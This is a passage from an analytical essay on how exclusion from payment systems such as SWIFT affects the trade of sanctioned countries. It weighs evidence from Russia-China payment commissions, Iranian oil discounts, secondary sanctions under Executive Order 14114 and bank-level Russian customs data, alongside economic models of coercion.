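Reports from 2026 disagree about how well payments from Russia to China work. Boris Titov, a Kremlin envoy, said in June that there were no longer any problems with these payments, although they still cost somewhat more than ordinary bank transfers, according to Balakirev, in *Спецпредставитель президента РФ*, a report by Russian state media. *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation* (Ma, 2026) reports that Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said the same month that payment routes were becoming "many times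 more complex" and that the additional banks often rejected payments without a detailed explanation. Vedyakhin's account deserves more weight because Titov had a political reason to call the problem solved, while Vedyakhin had less to gain from describing his own bank's difficulties.

The 0.2 percent commission comes from NIA-Federatsiya's *Расчеты малого и среднего бизнеса России с Китаем дешевеют на фоне роста* (2026), a July article that reads like bank publicity and gives no source for the number. The figure is for the cheapest transfers at some banks, while the 2024 commissions were charged by agents, so comparing them does not show a twentyfold fall. Many firms may not be getting that price. Vedomosti's *РСПП* (2026) reports that in September a vice-president of Russia's main business lobby cited estimates that up to 70 percent of the country's cross-border operations bypassed traditional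 banking infrastructure. Rowley and Baghdasaryan's *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow* (2026) reports that some of that business goes through A7, a state-backed Russian payments company that the US Treasury sanctioned in October.

The jump in 2024 fits the tax view well. The later fall is plausible but less well supported, and Vedyakhin's complaint suggests that some routes were getting harder to use.

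### The discount on Iranian oil

Iran's main oil customers are independent Chinese refiners, known as teapots. They usually pay less for Iranian Light, one of Iran's main grades, than the international benchmark, Brent. The discount grew from $3 a barrel in March 2025 to more than $6 that September, according to Business Insight's *Iran's oil discount to China widens amid record-high stocks at teapots*. It reached as much as $11 in early 2026, gCaptain reported. At an oil price of $80, discounts of $3 to $11 would equal a tax of about 4 to 14 percent, which seems close to the cost of Russian payments to China.

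The discount on Iranian oil is a poor measure of what exclusion from payment systems costs, because it also compensates refiners for the risk of American penalties and for trouble with shipping, and it changes with supply and demand. In September 2025 the main import hubs for China's independent refiners, known as teapots, held record stocks, and new American sanctions were hindering some of the ports. Early in 2026 Iranian sellers were also in a price war with Russian sellers, who were sending China oil that India had stopped buying.

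In July 2026 the discount doubled from about $2.50 to $5 in two weeks. The Straits Times' *Iranian oil hoard swells off Malaysia on weak Chinese demand* (2026) attributes the weak demand to refiners' very thin margins. The cost of payment probably did not change that much in that time.

A temporary American waiver gives some idea of how much legal risk matters. Iranian Light sold at about $10 below Brent before the 2026 war. On 20 March the United States waived some sanctions on Iranian oil already at sea, and by early April the oil was selling at $1 above Brent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian crude trades at a premium to Brent after US waives sanctions* (2026). Business Recorder's *China's teapots buy Iranian oil at premiums to Brent for first time* reports premiums of $1.50 to $2. The war had also made oil from the Persian Gulf scarce, so the waiver does not account for the whole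 change of $11 or $12. The waiver may also have made banks more willing to handle payments, so even without the scarcity, the price change would not separate the effect of payment problems from that of legal risk.

Brent is also a poor benchmark. In early July 2026, Iranian Light was offered at $2 to $3 below Brent, while two unsanctioned Gulf grades, Upper Zakum and Al-Shaheen, were $7 to $8 below it, according to S&P Global's *China's independent refiners turn to Middle East crude as discounts widen* (2026). The Iranian price included delivery to China, which may account for part of the difference between the grades, but the discount from Brent that month still can't be read as the price of being under sanctions.

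Some of Iran's payment costs may not appear in the discount. The refiner gets the discount when it buys the oil, but Iran may then have to pay more to move the money or convert it into something it can spend. Researchers in the Stanford Iranian Studies Program list high evasion costs separately from the steep discounts. A 4 percent payment cost on an $80 barrel would be $3.20, but Euronext's *Iranian oil slips to discount on poor Chinese demand despite tighter supply* put the whole discount at 50 cents to $1 in June 2026. Either payment cost much less than 4 percent, or Iran was bearing most of the cost outside the discount.

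These prices do not show exactly how much of each discount comes from payment problems. Payment problems probably account for less than half of the widest discounts, since stocks, rival sellers and legal risk can explain most of the changes. Commissions are better evidence for the view that exclusion acts as a tax on trade, because they are charges for the payment itself.

### Firms that cannot afford the tax

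The main objection is that an average commission leaves out the firms that have stopped trading. Suppose ten firms each import $1 million of goods. Agents ask five of them for a 4 percent commission and the other five for 15 percent, and the five asked for 15 percent stop importing. The average commission on the remaining payments is 4 percent, although the average firm was asked for 9.5 percent and half the trade has stopped.

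Small firms are the most likely to give up trading, because much of the cost of checking a payment is fixed. Checks that cost $8,000 add 0.8 percent to a $1 million order but 40 percent to a $20,000 one. Large exporters also have political support. In August 2024, when Chinese state banks were reportedly halting Russian transactions "en masse", smaller businesses and consumer goods companies had more trouble than commodity exporters, and payments in "priority areas" still went smoothly, according to The Moscow Times' *Delays and Rising Costs Hamper Russia-China Trade in August* (2024). The trade total for that year is therefore a poor measure of how small shops that imported from China fared.

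Defenders of the tax view can reply that small firms share the fixed costs. A trading house can combine 50 orders of $20,000 into one payment of $1 million, so the $8,000 check costs each customer $160. Banks have also begun to compete for this business. NIA-Federatsiya reports that contracts between Chinese companies and small and medium-sized clients of VTB, a large Russian state bank, were 53 percent higher in June 2026 than a year earlier. This figure comes from the bank itself, may partly reflect a recovery from a bad year, and doesn't count firms that had already closed.

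The reply is stronger for consumers than for firms. If a small importer of shoes closes and a larger one takes over its customers, people can still buy shoes, perhaps at a higher price. But importers can only pool orders when many customers want similar goods, so pooling may not help a hospital that needs a few boxes of an unusual drug. If every bank refuses the order, whatever the fee, the comparison with a tax no longer applies.

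## The view that the outcome depends on third parties

For almost two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Chinese, Turkish and Emirati banks could handle most Russian business at fairly low risk, so long as they kept the payments away from American banks. Their own governments had not joined the sanctions. On 22 December 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order under which those banks could lose access to the American financial system. Russian firms found it much harder to pay for imports that winter, even though SWIFT disconnected no more Russian banks.

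People who hold this view think exclusion might stop a target's economy if nearly all third parties refuse to do business with it, but works like a tax if enough of them continue.

### How hubs give governments power over outsiders

In *Weaponised Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why a government can influence so many outsiders at once. They start with how networks grow. A new bank joins the messaging network that most banks already use because it can reach the most partners there, which makes the network more attractive to the next bank. Eventually, a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A bank that dislikes a hub can't easily leave on its own, because its partners would still be using it.

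A government with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The first term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one watcher could observe everyone. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

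The United States used SWIFT to monitor payments before it used SWIFT to exclude anyone. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused and said the authorities should ask the banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a copy in Virginia. The Treasury then used the data to trace terrorists' money. The powers to monitor and to exclude reinforce each other, since a government that knows which bank is handling a payment can threaten that bank in particular.

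Jurisdiction is useful only with officials and laws to exercise it. SWIFT has its headquarters in the EU, but the EU has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. Farrell and Newman argue that the EU controlled SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously, with American prodding. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself, and the next month the EU banned messaging for listed Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted without American pressure, or that the United States could easily have acted against united European opposition. Their second doubt looks weaker after 2018, when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under an American threat that the EU opposed.

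They also acknowledge limits to their account. The oil market, for example, has many buyers and sellers and no single point of control, so a country can lose its payment connections and still find customers for its oil. The theory shows where a government can apply pressure, but not how much damage that pressure will do.

### What a threatened bank compares

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, put the threat into a mathematical model. A powerful country, which they call a hegemon, tells a foreign bank to do something costly or lose access to the services the hegemon controls. The bank complies if

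income with access − cost of complying ≥ income without access

Suppose a Turkish bank earns $400 million a year, including $20 million from Russian customers, but would earn only $150 million without its American accounts. It would rather give up the Russian customers and keep $380 million. The United States could demand sacrifices of up to $250 million before the bank would do better to refuse, and the three economists define power as this gap. A second bank with the same income but very little dollar business would still earn $390 million without its American accounts. It keeps its Russian customers because losing those accounts would reduce its income by only $10 million, less than the $20 million it earns from the Russians.

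A threat is more powerful when it covers several relationships at once. In an earlier model, set out in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger traced a hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across otherwise separate relationships. A bank that handles one forbidden Russian payment might lose its dollar accounts, its American investors and its dollar business with other banks.

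The model also helps to explain why banks often obey when their governments object. If 20 Turkish banks each give up $20 million of Russian business, each loses little, but Turkish exporters may lose a large market. No bank counts the exporters' loss when it decides. A separate paper from June 2026 by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger finds that a hegemon gains power from this kind of gap between what a firm loses by an action and what the action is worth to the hegemon. A hegemon that pressed the foreign government instead would lose some of this advantage, although that government might be able to influence firms that the hegemon can't reach. The Bank of China behaved as the model predicts over North Korea's accounts in Macau.

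### Why the last few percent matter most

Clayton and colleagues' most important result is that a party's power rises disproportionately as it comes close to controlling the whole supply. A simplified version of their calculation shows why.

Economists often treat a service with several suppliers as a CES bundle, short for constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, written σ, measures how readily customers switch. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to the others, customers cut their relative purchases from it by about σ percent. When σ is above 1, losing a supplier that had a share *s* of the spending multiplies the cost of the service by

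(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The formula follows from how the bundle's cost combines the suppliers' prices. The cost is a sum with one term for each supplier, raised to the power −1/(σ − 1), and each supplier's share of spending equals its share of that sum. Removing a supplier with share *s* leaves 1 − *s* of the sum, and raising this to the same power gives the factor by which the cost rises.

With σ = 3, losing half the supply multiplies the cost of payments by only 1.4, losing 90 percent by 3.2, and losing 99 percent by 10. Going from a 90 percent loss to a 99 percent loss therefore raises the cost far more than losing the first 50 percent.

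The effect on trade depends on how much trade relies on payment services. Suppose these services make up 1 percent of the cost of trading. In the Cobb-Douglas case, traders can partly replace them with other inputs, for example by hiring staff to arrange swaps of goods. In the Leontief case they can't, so every shipment needs as much payment service as before. The table shows the results for σ = 3 and for σ = 1.78, the value that Clayton and colleagues use for financial services.

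| Elasticity σ | Share of supply lost | Payment cost multiplied by | Rise in trade costs, Cobb-Douglas | Rise in trade costs, Leontief |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 50% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 90% | 3.2 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 99% | 10 | 2.3% | 9% |
| 1.78 | 50% | 2.4 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 1.78 | 90% | 19 | 3.0% | 18% |
| 1.78 | 99% | 366 | 6.1% | 366% |

In most of the table, exclusion makes trade more expensive but doesn't stop it. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of payments adds only 2 to 9 percent to the cost of trade. Only the figures in the bottom right corner suggest that trade would halt, and they combine three severe assumptions: almost nobody outside the controlling party offers payments, customers find it hard to switch suppliers, and nothing can substitute for a payment.

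As *s* approaches 1, the cost of payments rises without limit. In the Leontief case, trade costs double once payments cost 101 times as much as before. In the Cobb-Douglas case, payments would have to cost 2^100 times as much, a number with 31 digits. Trade stops in both cases when *s* equals 1, because both require some payment services. But if traders could replace payments more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2 between payments and everything else, losing payments completely would raise trade costs by about 1 percent. Even total control therefore stops trade only if traders lack a good enough substitute. Total control would also mean that traders had no outsiders left to turn to, and no sanctioning state has had it.

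The formula doesn't apply when σ is 1 or less. In that case, losing any supplier, even one with a tiny share, would make the service unobtainable. This doesn't fit rival banks well, since customers of a bank that closes can usually move to another. It fits the parts of a single payment better. A bank that can send messages but has no account to pay from can't make up for the missing account by sending more messages.

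These calculations assume that the remaining suppliers keep their prices and have room for new customers, and that customers have had time to adjust. Neither is likely to be true in the first weeks after a threat, so costs could rise further. The elasticity is also uncertain. Clayton and colleagues took 1.78 from earlier estimates for financial services and insurance, and they say that American financial power would dissipate quickly at 3 or above. They also assume that a country's own financial services are poor substitutes for foreign ones, with an elasticity of 0.89. Because that is below 1, losing all foreign financial services does unlimited damage in their model. They recognise that a more realistic model would let the elasticity vary in such extreme cases. The unlimited damage follows from their assumption and shouldn't count as evidence that exclusion can halt an economy.

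### What the United States controls with and without its allies

In 2019 the United States supplied on average 22 percent of the financial services that countries bought from abroad. Together with its allies, which Clayton and colleagues define to include the euro area, Britain, Japan and Switzerland, it supplied 78 percent. With σ at 1.78, a country that lost only the American services would pay 1.4 times as much for foreign financial services. If the allies joined in, it would pay about seven times as much. If enough other financial centres followed to bring the lost share to 95 percent, it would pay 47 times as much.

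This is the strongest argument for the third view. Outsiders' decisions mostly determine the share *s* in the formula, and small changes in *s* near the top of its range have large effects. Clayton and colleagues note that American power would increase considerably if the United States could induce a financial centre like Singapore to join its coalition.

The same arithmetic can help the target, since the cost multiple drops from 19 to 8 if the coalition's share falls from 90 to 80 percent. China therefore doesn't have to replace the dollar to weaken American power. Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative with a 10 percent market share would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. China would not gain all the power that the coalition lost, because a country that can use either provider depends less on both.

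Russia may be an example. By one set of estimates, the coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 percent before 2014 to about 84 percent afterwards. Russia also spent less on foreign financial services overall. Clayton and colleagues calculate that these changes roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, and suggest that this may partly explain why the 2022 sanctions had a muted effect. But the data are poor. They cover insurance and asset management as well as payments, statisticians have filled many gaps with estimates, and in another dataset the coalition's share is fairly stable. The calculated halving is therefore better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of what happened to Russia.

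### The order of December 2023

American law already reached many foreigners through the dollar, as it did the Indian company that sold tobacco to North Korea. Giumelli distinguishes such extraterritorial sanctions, which need some link to the sanctioning country, from secondary sanctions, which need none. If a Russian bank pays a Chinese bank in yuan, the payment never touches an American bank, so the United States cannot block it. But it can still use secondary sanctions to threaten the Chinese bank's other business.

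Nölke (2022), in *The weaponization of global payment infrastructures*, called secondary sanctions on correspondent banks "the most powerful weapon" of this kind. The United States had used them against Iran but not yet against Russia, and Nölke warned that doing so might lead to a confrontation with China and India.

Eighteen months later Biden signed Executive Order 14114. Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said Russia had "increasingly shifted certain trade and financial flows through third countries", according to Thompson Hine's *President Biden Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions Facilitating Certain Transactions* (2024). The order allowed the Treasury to penalise foreign banks for significant transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions*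 (2024) explains that the order covered conduct wholly outside the United States and indirect support, such as helping a customer with its own dealings with that base.

A bank could be liable whether it acted "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). It could lose its US correspondent accounts, or the Treasury could block its property, according to National Law Review's *New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide* (2023). Yellen promised "surgical" enforcement, but liability for unknowing mistakes gave banks a reason to refuse much more than arms deals. A bank processing a payment for machine tools can't be sure which factory will end up with them. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the military-industrial base to include everyone it had blocked under its main Russia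 order, among them Russia's largest banks.

Banks reacted before the Treasury had punished any large bank under the order. In March 2024 Reuters reported that Russian oil companies were waiting up to several months to be paid because banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had become more wary. First Abu Dhabi Bank and Dubai Islamic Bank had suspended several accounts linked to trade in Russian goods. Some large Turkish and Chinese state banks still processed payments, but took weeks or months to do so. By that summer many Russian importers had turned to payment agents.

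The order probably caused most of this change. Banks in three very different economies became more cautious within weeks of each other, after handling Russian business for nearly two years. None of their governments had adopted the American sanctions, and the Russian banks' SWIFT connections hadn't changed.

The effect on trade varied. China's exports to Russia fell by about 16 percent in March 2024 from a year earlier, but trade between the two countries still reached a record for the year. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a fifth over the year. One possible reason for the difference is that China has many small regional banks with little dollar business to lose, while Turkey's main banks borrow heavily from abroad. Another is that Russian buyers could replace Turkish goods more easily than Chinese ones. Turkey was also under American pressure to stop shipping goods with military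 uses, so payment problems can't account for the whole decline in its exports.

The 2024 commissions show how hard it is to infer the share of banks that withdrew. Suppose an ordinary transfer to China had cost 0.4 percent of the invoice, and an agent then charged 4 percent, the middle of the usual range in mid-2024. This tenfold increase would mean that Russian importers had lost 99 percent of their supply of payment services if σ = 3, or 83 percent if σ = 1.78. In both cases the remaining suppliers were enough to keep a great deal of trade going.

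### What had returned by 2026

By 2026 most Russian importers could pay Chinese suppliers again, using agents and smaller banks that had less to fear from the Treasury. There is little sign that the large banks had gone back to handling the payments openly, and Sberbank was still complaining of rejected payments in June 2026.

The yuan made this easier. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing Russian officials, that more than 90 percent of trade between Russia and China was in yuan and roubles. A Polish research centre put the yuan's share of Russian trade at 2 percent in February 2022. Some yuan payments go through CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, which is still far smaller than SWIFT. When a payment avoids American banks, the United States loses both the powers that Farrell and Newman describe, because the Treasury can neither see the payment pass nor stop it. The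 Treasury can still threaten the Chinese bank involved if it finds out about the payment, but that is harder.

Punishing a third party can also make it harder to deter, because threats work only while it still has something the United States can take away. In April 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Hengli Petrochemical, a Chinese refiner that it accused of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. Hengli said its supplier had guaranteed that the oil came from elsewhere, and announced that it would buy oil in yuan in future. In 2012 the United States cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank, from the dollar for dealing with Iranian banks. With little left to lose, the bank became a main channel for China's payments to Iran.

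Carrying out the threat against a major Chinese bank would be costly for the United States too. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates a break in trade between each pair of 80 economies, allowing buyers and sellers to find some new partners. It measures power by comparing the two sides' losses. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1 percent or less. The United States was the more powerful side in all 79 of its relationships, including the one with China.

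These results cover goods and services in general. They measure which side would lose more, not whether the side that loses less would accept its loss. Bessent was unwilling to risk the global financial system over Iran, although by this measure the United States would probably lose less than any country it fought. A small bank in a small country therefore has more reason to believe an American threat than one of China's largest banks does.

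Frequent threats also give other governments a reason to build alternatives. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, every country expects coercion, subsidises its own financial services and stops using the hegemon's. All of them end up worse off than if nobody had made threats, because each has a smaller and less efficient system. The hegemon would do better to promise restraint, if others believed the promise. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and in their more general model countries can separate partially. The growth of yuan payments since 2022 is consistent with partial separation, although China also had commercial reasons to promote its currency.

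### What would count against the view

The third view can explain almost any outcome after the event if one infers outsiders' compliance from whether trade collapsed. Testing it requires measuring what outsiders did separately from what happened to trade. The view would be hard to defend if nearly all foreign banks refused a country's business and its imports barely changed, or if its imports collapsed while foreign banks were still willing to handle the payments.

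The events of 2024 mostly support this view. Third parties changed their behaviour while the target's formal exclusion stayed the same, and payments became slower and more expensive. But the effect on total trade with China was small. Many of the third parties who affected the outcome were also agents and small banks rather than the large institutions that the United States had threatened, and this fits the tax view equally well.

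Iran and Russia allow a broader comparison. The United States was already strongly threatening banks that dealt with Iran when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, but most banks that dealt with Russia faced no comparable threat until almost two years after the invasion. If third parties decide the outcome, Iran should have lost a much larger share of its trade after 2012 than Russia did after 2022, even after accounting for the oil embargo against Iran and the greater size of Russia's economy.

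## How much trade Iran and Russia lost

The three views differ first on how much trade an excluded country loses and for how long. Iran and Russia are the largest economies whose banks SWIFT has disconnected. Iran's record is longer, but restrictions on its oil and its payments changed at almost the same times, so their effects are hard to separate. Russia's customs records for 2016 and 2017 list a bank for most shipments, so economists can compare the customers of different banks.

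### Iran in 2012, 2016 and 2018

SWIFT has disconnected Iranian banks twice and reconnected them once, and Iran's economy changed direction around the time of each change. The figures below are rounded, and estimates of oil exports after 2018 vary widely because Iran concealed many cargoes.

| Date | SWIFT | Oil exports | Rial on the free market | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Disconnection | From 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to just over 1 million in 2013 | Lost about half its dollar value in 2012 | Fell in 2012 and 2013 |
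| January 2016 | Reconnection | Back above 2 million barrels a day within the year | Little change | Grew strongly in 2016 |
| November 2018 | Second disconnection | From about 2.5 million barrels a day in spring 2018 to under half a million at the lowest | Lost more than half its dollar value in 2018 | Fell in 2018 and 2019 |

The effect of disconnection from SWIFT is hard to isolate because oil restrictions changed each time too. In January 2012 EU governments agreed to ban imports of Iranian oil but let existing contracts run until 1 July. A new American law also exposed foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank to penalties. SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks in March, before the embargo took full effect. Europe had been buying about half a million barrels a day, so the embargo alone accounts for about a third of the fall in exports. The other two-thirds can't simply be attributed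 to SWIFT, because Asian refiners were also buying less under American pressure and European insurers had stopped covering Iranian cargoes.

Iran's imports are also a poor measure of the effect of exclusion from payment systems, because a country that earns less from oil has less to spend abroad even if all its payments go through.

In 2018, by contrast, the rial fell before SWIFT suspended the Iranian banks. The United States left the nuclear agreement in May, and the rial reached its lowest point of the year in late September. The suspension came in November, and by the end of the year the rial had regained some of its value. The disconnection therefore looks like a minor cause of that year's currency crisis, but traders had known for months that it might happen, and the rial tends to fall when governments announce sanctions, before the sanctions take effect.

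After Iranian banks were reconnected to SWIFT in 2016, oil exports recovered quickly because European refiners could legally buy Iranian oil again. Foreign banks were much slower to return. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (Laudati and Pesaran, 2021) reports that many companies and banks outside the United States hesitated to deal with Iran because they feared the remaining American sanctions and worried about money laundering, unclear ownership and the weakness of Iran's own banks. Iranian banks could use SWIFT again, but they still lacked willing correspondent banks. This suggests that the loss of SWIFT access had been a smaller obstacle than the fear of penalties.

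### An estimate from newspaper coverage

Laudati and Pesaran wanted to measure what sanctions had cost Iran since 1989. Iran has had no clear periods with and without sanctions to compare, so they built an index of sanctions intensity from coverage in six leading newspapers. The index runs from 0 to 1, rising when governments impose or tighten sanctions and falling when they lift them.

They then related the index to Iran's economic growth in each quarter. In simplified form, the equation is

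growth = a + λ × (last quarter's growth) + ψ₀ × (sanctions now) + ψ₁ × (sanctions last quarter) + world conditions + error

The world conditions include oil prices and growth in other countries, so that a global recession isn't counted as an effect of sanctions. Because growth in one quarter affects growth in the next, the long-run effect of a lasting rise in the index is (ψ₀ + ψ₁)/(1 − λ). If λ were 0.2, for example, an initial loss of 1 percentage point would eventually become 1.25 points.

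By one estimate, Iran's economy could have grown by about 4 to 5 percent a year without sanctions, instead of 3 percent. Over the 31 years to 2020, that difference would have made the economy 35 to 80 percent larger.

| President | Sanctions index | Growth per year | Rial's fall per year | Inflation per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rafsanjani, 1989–1997 | 0.11 | 5.2% | 16.6% | 21.2% |
| Khatami, 1997–2005 | 0.15 | 4.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
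| Ahmadinejad, 2005–2013 | 0.38 | 1.7% | 17.1% | 18.2% |
| Rouhani, 2013–2021 | 0.34 | 0.8% | 25.3% | 19.6% |

Iran's economic growth was much lower in the two periods of heavy sanctions. Inflation was high under all four presidents, and Laudati and Pesaran trace only the last two of Iran's currency crises directly to sanctions. Their model includes an index of newspaper coverage of sanctions but still leaves more than 80 percent of the variation in growth unexplained. Newspapers may also write more about sanctions when Iran's economy is already in trouble, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

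The index combines oil embargoes, asset freezes, trade bans and payment restrictions, so the estimate can't isolate the effect of exclusion from SWIFT. An earlier study that Laudati and Pesaran describe has the same limitation. It compared Iran with a "synthetic" Iran, built from a weighted average of 13 other countries, and attributed the whole gap between the two economies to sanctions. It found that sanctions had reduced Iran's output by as much as 17 percent between 2011 and 2014. By both estimates, Iran became much poorer than it might have been, though it kept trading.

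Part of the reason is that Iranian firms found other customers. Laudati and Pesaran cite a study of exports from 2006 to 2011 that found Iran redirected two-thirds of its sanctioned non-oil exports to countries that had not joined the sanctions. Large exporters suffered less than small ones. Oil and gas fell from 96 percent of Iran's exports in 1979 to about 60 percent in 2018.

After 2018 much of this trade moved outside ordinary banking. Azad (2024), in *Saddled with SWIFT*, quotes the head of Iran's trade promotion agency as saying that about 90 percent of the country's $100 billion of trade in 2021 bypassed the international banking system. The official was boasting, and the figure is probably not exact. Azad also reports that intermediaries who moved export earnings home from China could keep as much as 20 percent of the money, well above the commissions that Russian importers paid in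 2024. Even the Bank of Kunlun, which had kept serving Iran after losing access to the dollar in 2012, joined other Chinese banks in refusing Iranian business after 2018.

### Comparing the customers of Russian banks

The evidence from Russia is better because SWIFT disconnected some Russian banks and left others connected. Yang Jiao and Shang-Jin Wei use this difference in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*.

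SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March 2022: VTB, Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya, Sovcombank and the state development bank VEB. On 14 June it disconnected Sberbank, Credit Bank of Moscow and Rosselkhozbank. In 2016 these ten banks handled about 24 percent of Russia's imports by value and 33 percent of its exports. Gazprombank and Alfa-Bank, two other large banks, kept their connections.

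Jiao and Wei bought Russian customs records for 2016 to 2023 from a Chinese data company. The records name banks only for 2016 and 2017, but most firms had steady banking relationships, and nearly 90 percent used a single bank for their trade with a given country. The economists therefore assigned each firm to the bank it had mainly used in 2017 for trade with each country, and followed its trade from January 2020 to December 2023.

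Their method compares like with like. Take German pumps arriving in Russia in September 2022. The calculation asks whether imports by VTB's old customers had fallen further below their usual level than imports by Alfa-Bank's old customers had. Both groups faced the same export controls and the same demand for pumps, so these can't explain a difference between them. The equation is

ln(trade) = usual level for this bank, product, country and season + conditions for this product and country this month + β₁ × (March SWIFT ban) + β₂ × (June SWIFT ban) + β₃ × (Western bank, after the invasion) + error

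A coefficient β corresponds to a change in trade of e^β − 1, so the first coefficient for imports from the West, −0.277, means a fall of 24 percent. The third coefficient measures the change for customers of Western-owned banks operating in Russia. The table gives the results for all three groups.

| Group of customers | Imports from the West | Imports from elsewhere | Exports to the West | Exports to elsewhere |
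|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven banks disconnected in March | −24% | −8% | −19% | 0% |
| Three banks disconnected in June | −37% | +6% | −17% | −7% |
| Western-owned banks | −49% | −27% | −23% | −13% |

Losing access to SWIFT mainly damaged Russia's trade with countries that had sanctioned it anyway. Imports from other countries fell slightly among customers of the banks cut off in March and rose slightly among customers of those cut off in June. Jiao and Wei also find that the March ban's effect on non-Western imports faded over time.

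Trade with the West fell partly because the exclusions interacted with export controls. When Jiao and Wei leave out all goods under EU or American export controls, the falls in imports from the West shrink to 11 percent for the March banks and 32 percent for the June banks. They suggest that a European exporter has less reason to apply for a licence for a controlled product if its Russian customer can't pay. By their calculation, such interactions reduced Russia's imports from the West by an additional sum of more than $11 billion a year.

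This comparison can't separate the loss of SWIFT messaging from the loss of dollar accounts. Before SWIFT disconnected the seven March banks, the United States had frozen the assets of all of them, which barred American banks from dealing with them. Banks can replace a messaging service more easily than dollar accounts, so the loss of SWIFT alone probably did less damage than the table suggests.

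### Losses by trading partner

The effect on imports varied widely by supplier country. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Imports from | March SWIFT ban | June SWIFT ban | Western-owned banks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| European Union | −24% | −42% | −46% |
| United States | −53% | −74% | −84% |
| Other Western countries | −24% | +26% | −69% |
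| China | −5% | +9% | −35% |
| India | +23%* | −2%* | −12%* |
| Turkey | −1%* | +5%* | +39% |
| Former Soviet countries | −22% | −28% | +35%* |
| All other countries | −35% | −15% | −41% |

The SWIFT bans barely reduced imports from China. But imports from the last group, which contains dozens of countries that never sanctioned Russia, fell by 35 percent after the March ban. Jiao and Wei suggest that firms trading with those countries had fewer ways to limit the damage. The figures for former Soviet countries are less reliable because the customs records leave out much of Russia's trade with its customs union partners, such as Kazakhstan and Belarus.

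Jiao and Wei convert these percentages into dollars using 2021 trade. Their figures imply that Russia lost about $66 billion of imports a year, including $35 billion from the European Union, $20 billion from the countries in the last row and $6 billion from China. The implied loss of exports is $19 billion, but this total is less reliable. It includes a $1.2 billion gain in exports to the EU after the March ban, even though the estimate behind that gain is negative.

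### The withdrawal of Western banks

About $40 billion of the $66 billion comes from the customers of Western-owned banks. In 2016 these banks handled at least 39 percent of Russian imports by value, and Citibank alone processed 15 percent of import transactions, more than any Russian bank.

No Western government had generally required banks to leave Russia. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan announced their departures on 10 March 2022, Deutsche Bank followed a day later, and Citi said on 15 March that it would wind down its commercial banking there. Shareholders and the public had pressed them to leave, and their executives may also have feared further sanctions. This kind of over-compliance seems to have reduced Russia's trade more than the SWIFT bans did.

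Some banks that announced an exit from Russia stayed. Between 2021 and 2023, according to figures that Jiao and Wei took from Russia's central bank, HSBC's assets in Russia fell by 62 percent and Deutsche Bank's by 46 percent, while those of the Austrian bank Raiffeisen grew by 28 percent and those of the Hungarian bank OTP by 141 percent. Total imports fell by 42 percent among customers of Western banks that shrank relative to the Russian banking sector, but by only 11 percent among customers of those that grew faster than the sector. This difference suggests that the banks' withdrawal contributed to the loss of imports.

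The check doesn't rule out that some imports fell because companies left Russia. Many of Citibank's and HSBC's customers were probably subsidiaries of Western companies, some of which left in 2022 for their own reasons. A car maker that closes its Russian factory stops importing parts whatever its bank does, but in the comparison that loss would count as an effect of the bank. The 49 percent fall in imports from the West therefore probably overstates the banks' effect. The 27 percent fall in imports from other countries is harder to explain this way, though a departing company may also have bought parts from China.

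### Firms that stopped trading

The average fall of 37 percent after the SWIFT bans came mostly from firms that stopped importing, rather than from every firm importing less. After the June ban, the number of firms importing a given product from a given Western country fell by 29 percent among customers of the disconnected banks. The firms that continued imported only about 2 percent less, a change too small to distinguish from zero. After the March ban, the number of firms fell by 12 percent, and imports by the remaining firms barely changed.

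A firm that stopped importing German pumps but kept importing German valves counts as having ended one trade and continued another. Fewer companies therefore closed or stopped importing altogether than these percentages suggest.

One would expect this pattern if fixed costs drive out small importers while large ones continue. The withdrawal of Western banks, by contrast, reduced the number of firms importing from the West by 26 percent and also cut the imports of those that continued by 18 percent.

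### From dollars to yuan

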